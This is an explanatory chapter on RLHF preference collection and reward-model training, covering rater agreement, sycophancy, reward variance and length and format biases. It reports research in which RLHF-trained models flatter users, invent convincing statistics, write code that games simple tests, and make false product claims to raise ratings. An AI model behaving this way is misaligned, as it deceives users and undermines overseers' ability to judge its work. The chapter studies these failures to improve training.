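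### How raters record a judgement

A rater can choose between two answers or score each one. Choosing is simpler, and it avoids the problem that two raters who like an answer equally may score it differently. However, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, and separate scores preserve more of the differences between people's views.

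As a compromise, many projects ask raters to choose an answer and say how much better it is. Wang and colleagues used six options, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no tie. Raters could also reject both answers, and had to justify their choice in a sentence or two. The ratings still depend on who gives them. Raters from one contractor often called an answer "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often said "slightly better". The contractors may have trained people differently, or the multilingual prompts may have produced answers of more similar quality.

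Bai and colleagues also recorded the strength of each preference, but they used it only to discard the weakest ones and treated the rest equally.

### Raters and their instructions

Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers mainly by the quality of their writing, expecting that people who held interesting conversations would judge answers well. They let the raters decide what "helpful" meant, but told them that "lying isn't helpful". This approach was cheap, but the raters did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with broken web links.

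For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave prospective raters a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Ziegler and colleagues added about 100 example comparisons to their instructions. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering experience for code and fluency for other languages. Their raters, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, could search the internet but could not use a language model.

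Detailed instructions make raters more consistent, but if the instructions contain a mistake, raters can repeat it across their comparisons, as with InstructGPT's excessive hedging. A small trial helps catch such mistakes, because the developer can read the answers raters prefer and judge whether a model that always wrote that way would be any good.

### How many comparisons, and when to collect more

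Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The accuracy of their preference model (their name for a reward model) rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons helped about as much as going from 25,000 to 50,000.

Old comparisons also become less useful as the policy improves, because few of them involve answers as good as those it now produces. Bai and colleagues found that their preference model was less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly. They suggest this is because good answers are harder to tell apart and the data contained fewer of them.

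Bai and colleagues responded by collecting comparisons in three rounds. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used answers from the starting model. For the next 52,000, a preference model trained on the first round usually selected each answer from 16 candidates. The last 22,000 used answers from RLHF policies, which the team retrained and returned to raters about once a week for roughly five weeks. Raters preferred the policies from the last round to those trained only on the first two. The raters probably improved during the project, and the later policies had more data, so the team also ran a comparison with the amount of data held fixed to support their conclusion.

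A developer can check whether to collect new comparisons by having raters compare a few hundred pairs of the current policy's answers. If the reward model agrees with the raters much less often than it did on the original data, the old comparisons no longer cover what the policy writes.

### What agreement between raters implies

Raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers.

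Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and two raters each find it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. With a = 0.73, p is about 0.84. The majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.93.

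| Two raters agree | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

Stiennon and colleagues report figures that we can use to test this model. On part of their data, one rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. If every rater and researcher were right 83% of the time, the formula would predict a rise in agreement from 72% to 78%, very close to the reported figures. However, this test would not detect mistakes that raters and researchers both tend to make.

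Mistakes of that kind make voting much less useful. Suppose a quarter of the comparisons contain a trap, such as a confident answer with a well-hidden error, and each rater is right on only 40% of those and 89% of the rest. Two raters still agree 73% of the time overall, just as before. But one rater is now right only 77% of the time, and a majority of three only 81%. A very large panel would be right on all the ordinary comparisons and wrong on all the traps, so it would be right 75% of the time, slightly less often than a single rater.

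A developer can't tell how good the labels are from agreement alone, because raters may share a bias. Collecting several labels for each comparison reduces the effect of carelessness and random error, but correcting a shared bias requires better information or different raters. Even when the errors are random, labeling three different comparisons once each may be more useful than labeling one comparison three times, which costs the same.

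Filtering makes agreement even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per sample, kept the three closest to each other and discarded the sample if those three still differed widely. They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and attribute part of that score to the filtering. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, warns that projects can manufacture high agreement by removing the people or labels that differ.

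### Sycophancy in the comparisons

Raters may share a bias toward answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It predicted 71% of them correctly, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

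Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters therefore rewarded sycophancy, but it was only one of many influences on their choices.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of answers, choosing between a helpful correction and a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 behaved similarly, preferring the sycophantic answer 45% of the time for the hardest group. When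 the correction came without an explanation, the model preferred the sycophantic answer for 95% of all the misconceptions. The researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates, which made these answers unusually persuasive, so we can't infer from these rates how often ordinary comparisons go wrong.

Agreement is also often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader assess both the user's claim and how far each answer supported it. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

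| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where the user is right. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, is the worrying exception. Its votes strongly favor answers that endorse invalid claims about morality or personal relationships. Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, shows almost no such preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project collected its data may explain part of the difference. But the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one collection choice.

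### How training amplifies a small bias

A modest bias in the comparisons can become a strong one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In theory, training with a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the KL coefficient, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If every answer that agrees with the user earns Δ more reward than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(Δ/β).

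Suppose a prompt contains a false claim, and raters prefer the answer that agrees with it 62% of the time. A standard reward model represents this preference as a score difference of log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. If the reference model agrees with the claim 20% of the time, the trained policy will agree 40% of the time when β is 0.5, 65% when it is 0.25 and 97% when it is 0.1. With a low enough β, training can turn a modest majority preference among raters into a policy that almost always agrees with the false claim.

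The effect disappears if the reference model never agrees with the claim, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied. It can also reverse if raters object strongly enough to a few of the agreeing answers. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 2% of the time in a tenth. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is then slightly negative, so a standard reward model scores the corrections higher on average.

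To see how often real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a mistake and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the result more sycophantic on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, but less sycophantic on the rest.

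This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects. Choosing answers with the Claude 2 preference model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so base training and SFT probably contributed too. Lambert gives a well-known later case in which an April 2025 version of GPT-4o validated a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

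Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be worse when raters write their own prompts, as in Bai and colleagues' design, because a rater who believes something false will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They did not test this, but having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers is an easy precaution. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. This requires detecting such agreement reliably, and training may favor agreeing answers that the detector misses.

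The same amplification can happen with any bias raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this reasoning to changes in the raters' state while they work.

### What raters cannot see

Sycophancy involves raters preferring the wrong thing, but raters can also want the right answer and fail to recognise it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF training makes this failure more likely.

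In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

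For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two policies, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because they had noticed that the students relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table compares the raters' mistakes on answers written before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

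| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more correct. This was not because the raters had become lazier, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540).

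The models had become better at defending wrong answers. The reading model invented more convincing statistics and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed all of the three to five tests a student typically wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models did improve at the tasks and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

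The reading raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, and guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time, so this was a severe test. The models were also small by current standards. The programming reward was only a stand-in for human judgement, but a fairly good one. It correlated with the students' judgements at 0.59, while theirs correlated with each other at 0.63.

Later research found a similar pattern in sales advice. *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes a chatbot that helped customers choose between products and learned from their ratings at the end of the conversation. Its ratings rose during training, but customers made worse purchases. One policy recommended televisions to a customer who needed 8K resolution and claimed that two had it, when none did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a model's answers received the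 top satisfaction rating after RLHF. In a similar marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

### Helping raters judge better

Giving raters more time is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. People with no time limit produced the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task, so careful readers can find them. However, the first reward model in the table was also trained on untimed judgements, and the policy trained with it still misled raters. Those judgements were of arguments by people and GPT-4, which suggests that raters need to spend the extra time on the policy's own answers, including its latest ones.

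Help from AI has produced mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested assistance on a wider range of tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by an AI agent. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters and used the majority view of three people. One kind of assistant offered three possible answers, each with a short rationale. Another split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5% with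 the two kinds of assistant.

A more serious problem, which the averages didn't show, was that the AI model's help made people less accurate on questions that the model got wrong. They were right about 36% of the time without help and only 21–22% of the time with it. Help made people more accurate on questions that the model got right, so it moved their judgements towards the model's, including its mistakes. In two of the datasets, the first assistant sometimes ranked a wrong answer highest but also offered the right one. In those cases, raters who picked from its list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time, even though they couldn't see the ranking. A developer who gives raters an assistant should measure how often the raters catch its errors as well as their overall accuracy.

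Experts can recognise errors that others miss, but choosing between answers still takes judgement, and experts can disagree. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) says the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. They used a five-point scale, which gives people more ways to disagree than a choice between two answers, so this figure doesn't show that they did worse than InstructGPT's raters. But a majority vote between the two experts would have left half of the dataset without a clear label.

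Liang and colleagues suggest judging an answer by what happens after someone acts on it. Their method simulates a customer's purchase and shows the rater whether the product met the customer's needs before asking for a rating. They measured the real value of the advice as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer pays $500 when a suitable product was available for $400, the advice scores 0.8. The average score rose throughout training and ended above zero when ratings were based on simulated outcomes, but it eventually fell below zero with ordinary ratings.

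A language model played the customers and raters in most of these experiments. In a later study with real people, users also made better choices with the chatbot trained on outcomes and were more satisfied with it. The method suits decisions with a clear outcome that appears soon enough to simulate. It would be much harder to apply to career advice or an essay.

### When people want different things

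People sometimes disagree about which answer is better because their preferences differ, not because someone made a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that preferences about AI answers vary with the person and the context in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The paper argues that the standard practice of pooling everyone's choices into one reward hides disagreement between equally reasonable views.

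Pooling comparisons from people who disagree can produce a policy that almost always follows the majority. Suppose 60% of users want short answers, 40% want detailed ones, and each person always votes accordingly. A reward model trained on all the votes gives short answers a score about 0.4 higher, which accurately reflects the split. But if the reference model is equally likely to write either kind, a policy trained with β = 0.1 will write short answers 98% of the time.

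Sometimes no single set of scores can represent the votes. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Scores can't reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites results of this type to argue that combining diverse preferences into one reward requires a choice about values.

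The outvoted annotators may also be the ones with more at stake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups judge whether content is safe. For most groups, the models identified samples that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. Training a reward model on the majority label would leave out those objections. Wang and colleagues discard samples with wide disagreement, which removes careless labels but can also remove this information.

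Developers can at least recruit raters who resemble the intended users, keep each rater's label and record who gave it. They can then check whether the other raters consistently outvote one group. Personalised models can give different people different answers, but they may flatter people more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points.

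### Labels from AI

AI judges now supply many of the comparisons. They are fast and can apply the same criteria to every pair. Careful human judgement is more expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct judgement in the reading task and up to $9 in the programming task. At $3 each, three judgements on each of 40,000 comparisons would cost $360,000.

Early AI labels had known weaknesses. GPT-4, which labelled several popular datasets in 2023, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it, according to Wang and colleagues. They also found that the order of the answers influenced their human raters less than it usually influences AI judges. On RewardBench, a test of how well a judge picks the better answer, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels. AI judges have improved since then, but Wang and colleagues noted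 in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data despite having the strongest models.

An AI judge's ratings also depend on its instructions, and reasonable-sounding ones can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained one 3-billion-parameter model with criteria that emphasised the value and another with criteria that suppressed it. The models trained to emphasise values inappropriately agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and was still growing when training stopped at 1,000.

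The effect is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values likely to cause it. With 20 values chosen at random, the difference went in both directions. But AI labels clearly don't eliminate the problem of instructions that reward the wrong thing.

People and AI judges do make different mistakes, which is a reason to use both. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the unassisted human panels on 62.5%, but at least one of them was right on 78.0%. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a human panel added more to one model's judgement than the other model did. (Shi and colleagues chose questions that AI models found difficult, so the accuracy figures don't describe routine labelling.)

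When people and the AI disagree, it is hard to know which to believe. Jain and colleagues got better results on fact-checking by using the AI's confidence to decide when to rely on people. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairs of judges. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the more accurate judge alone.

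## Training and testing the reward model

The reward model turns the raters' comparisons into scores, and most of its standard design follows from one assumption about how people choose.

### From choices to scores

The assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength p, a positive number, and says that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

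P = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. To let the model output any number, positive or negative, we write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the answer's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r₁ then gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

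Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. As in SFT, the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, here the one the model gave to the rater's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so it predicts that a rater will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater prefers the first answer and 1.31 if the rater prefers the second. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, which is a useful baseline when reading a training log.

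The gradient raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. In the example, that probability is 0.27 if the label is the expected one and 0.73 if it is reversed. Surprising labels therefore change the model most, which is one reason that mistakes in the comparisons are harmful. Even ideal scores leave some loss, because people disagree. If raters prefer the first answer 73% of the time, the best possible difference between the scores is 1 and the average loss is 0.58.

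The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the loss either. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for tax advice therefore does not mean that the poem is better. This rarely matters in reinforcement learning if the algorithm subtracts the average score for each prompt, but it matters if a developer wants to discard every answer below a fixed score.

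The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. People are not always this consistent, but Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

Some developers also use the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score difference inside the loss, with a larger m for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the pair above has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Lambert says no variant of the loss has become standard.

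### Architecture, starting model and training time

The reward model takes the prompt and answer together as input. By the last token, the network has condensed them into a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), and a new final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce the score. In practice, developers train the whole network. If they trained only the final layer, they would be fitting a logistic regression to the differences between the lists for the two answers being compared, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out.

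A reward model usually starts from the SFT model or another model with some post-training, and the choice has a large effect. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several open models on the same data. On mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but produced reward models with different strengths, so some of what a model learns in post-training seems to carry over to the reward model. Training data mattered too. One collection of comparisons helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped most with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average score.

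Most developers make a single pass over the comparisons, because reward models overfit easily. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model overfit even in one pass when they shuffled all the pairs together, because an answer ranked among nine appears in eight pairs and the model trained on it repeatedly. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helps. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained for two passes, and the extra pass didn't inherently make the policies trained with them worse. The number of passes is best tuned on held-out comparisons.

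### Accuracy and benchmarks

The basic test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Errors in the labels limit this figure. If each label is right 84% of the time, as the earlier calculation suggested for InstructGPT's raters, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of them. A model that was right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the raters', would match 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 70%.

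Benchmarks avoid some of this noise by using questions with a defensible right answer. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of them from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, since a reward model may already have trained on prompts from public tests. For most prompts, the reward model must score a correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This is harder than comparing pairs. A model that ranks the correct answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

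The six areas need different ways to decide what is correct. Programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". For factual accuracy, two language models must agree on the label. An area called Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

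The leading model in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 overall. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0 for a system that consults written criteria and tools, and 86.0 when the system also had reference material for each question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists results for 188 models and marks the benchmark as not saturated, meaning it can still separate good models from better ones.

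A reward model can also score well because it was tuned to a particular test. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed more closely for their own models than for other developers' models, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

### Does a better score mean a better policy?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

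The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. They used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and 60.3 after DPO. Poor reward models gave poor results, but all the suitable ones with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model.

Some reward models with high scores did much worse than this. Those built on Llama Instruct often failed to improve the Tülu policy, even though Llama Instruct and Tülu descend from the same base model. Training a reward model on prompts unlike those used for PPO also hurt performance. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

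Other studies have also found that reward models with higher test scores don't reliably produce better language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when the accuracy measure ignored errors unlikely to affect training.

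### Reward variance

One reason is that accuracy only measures whether answers are in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which for a prompt x and policy π is

Var[r(x, y)] = average over answers y from π of (r(x, y) − r̄)²

where r̄ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. The variance is high when the reward model clearly separates answers the policy is likely to write.

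A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give a policy almost nothing to learn from. For example, it could score gibberish −1 and every fluent answer between 0.900 and 0.901, always in the right order. A policy that already writes fluently would get almost the same reward for every answer, so subtracting the average would leave almost no signal. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding information, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

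Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the policy's average reward to rise by a fixed amount. That minimum is proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times longer. This holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof uses the fact that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly, so the policy cannot soon escape the flat region where it started.

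Two further theorems apply to a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each possible answer. The first is that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it much faster. The inaccurate model can do this by scoring one good answer far above the others, even if it ranks nearly all of those wrongly. The second is that which of two reward models trains faster can depend on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers but similar scores to another's.

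These theorems assume exact gradients, which no developer can compute for a real language model, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with answers from various models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward, so they could measure real improvement without paying raters.

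The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback's answers and the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. For comparison, they also trained the policy directly on the true reward.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
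|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy-written pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the strongest, at 0.94.

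Accuracy is not harmful, even though the correlation was negative. The experiment compared only a handful of rewards, and one of them was built to be accurate but slow, which pulls the correlation down. The imperfect models' advantage was also temporary, since their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse with longer training. More accurate models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. A reward model needs both accuracy and variance, and variance matters most when training is short.

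Shang and colleagues, from the same research group, add that some reward errors can help. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, training on these correct rewards led the policy to give it almost every time, and progress then stalled. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 let the policy learn the best answer directly. Whether an error helps depends on the policy's starting probabilities, which ordinary benchmarks don't take into account.

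### Testing on the policy's own answers

Developers must therefore test a reward model on answers from the policy it will train. In the table above, the model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers was the most accurate of the five on that dataset, at 76.2%, but the least accurate on the policy's answers, at 58.7%. A developer who tested the five models only on held-out UltraFeedback data would have chosen that one.

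A reasonable test is to take a few hundred of the prompts planned for reinforcement learning and sample several answers to each from the starting policy. Raters compare some pairs of answers, and the developer measures the reward model's accuracy, which is how often it prefers the same answer as the raters. The developer can also measure how much the reward model's scores vary among answers to the same prompt, which doesn't require raters. If accuracy is low, the reward model needs to be trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers. If accuracy is good but the scores barely differ within a prompt, reinforcement learning is likely to be slow, and harder prompts or a more varied policy may help.

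Even the best accuracy measures poorly predict how well the trained policy will perform, so a short training run with each of the two or three leading reward models is worthwhile. Raters should judge the resulting policies, because a rise in a reward model's score doesn't show that the score is right.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

Two reward models can have the same accuracy even if one's errors are scattered and the other's share a cause. Reinforcement learning tends to average out scattered errors, but it can exploit consistent ones. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss pushes a reward model to use any feature that predicts the raters' choices, even one unrelated to quality. If raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time, a reward model that uses only length can reduce its loss from 0.69 to 0.67.

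Length was the most obvious of these features in early work. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three RLHF settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over SFT. They traced this bias mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the comparisons. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, however, length accounted for only about a third of the RLHF model's lead over SFT.

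The simplest correction is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. If a reward model adds 0.002 points per extra token among equally good answers, 300 unnecessary tokens earn 0.6 points, and a penalty of 0.002 per token cancels that gain. But the same penalty also lowers the reward for answers that need to be long. Developers can instead balance the comparisons so that the preferred answer is the shorter one about half the time. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to. Discarding the length output before reinforcement learning nearly removes the correlation between reward and length.

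Formatting causes a similar problem. RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, presents the same right and wrong answers in several styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. In its Easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score 50%. The table uses scores collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

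| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first model did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was better presented, although its Normal score shows that it could often tell right answers from wrong ones. This bias is much weaker in the newer Skywork models, especially the larger ones. Correcting a biased model is harder. The method in *Patterning in Practice* raised one reward model's Hard score by 10.2 points, but only to 52.6, and its average improved only modestly.

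*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models also favoured answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Reward models can instead favour caution if the raters' instructions encourage it, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests.

A developer can test for all three biases by taking answers of known quality, changing only the length, formatting or expressed confidence, and scoring them again. If removing the bullet points from a correct answer lowers its score more than introducing a factual error does, the policy will learn to use bullet points. Averaging several reward models helps only if they don't share the bias.

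### Reward models that write a critique

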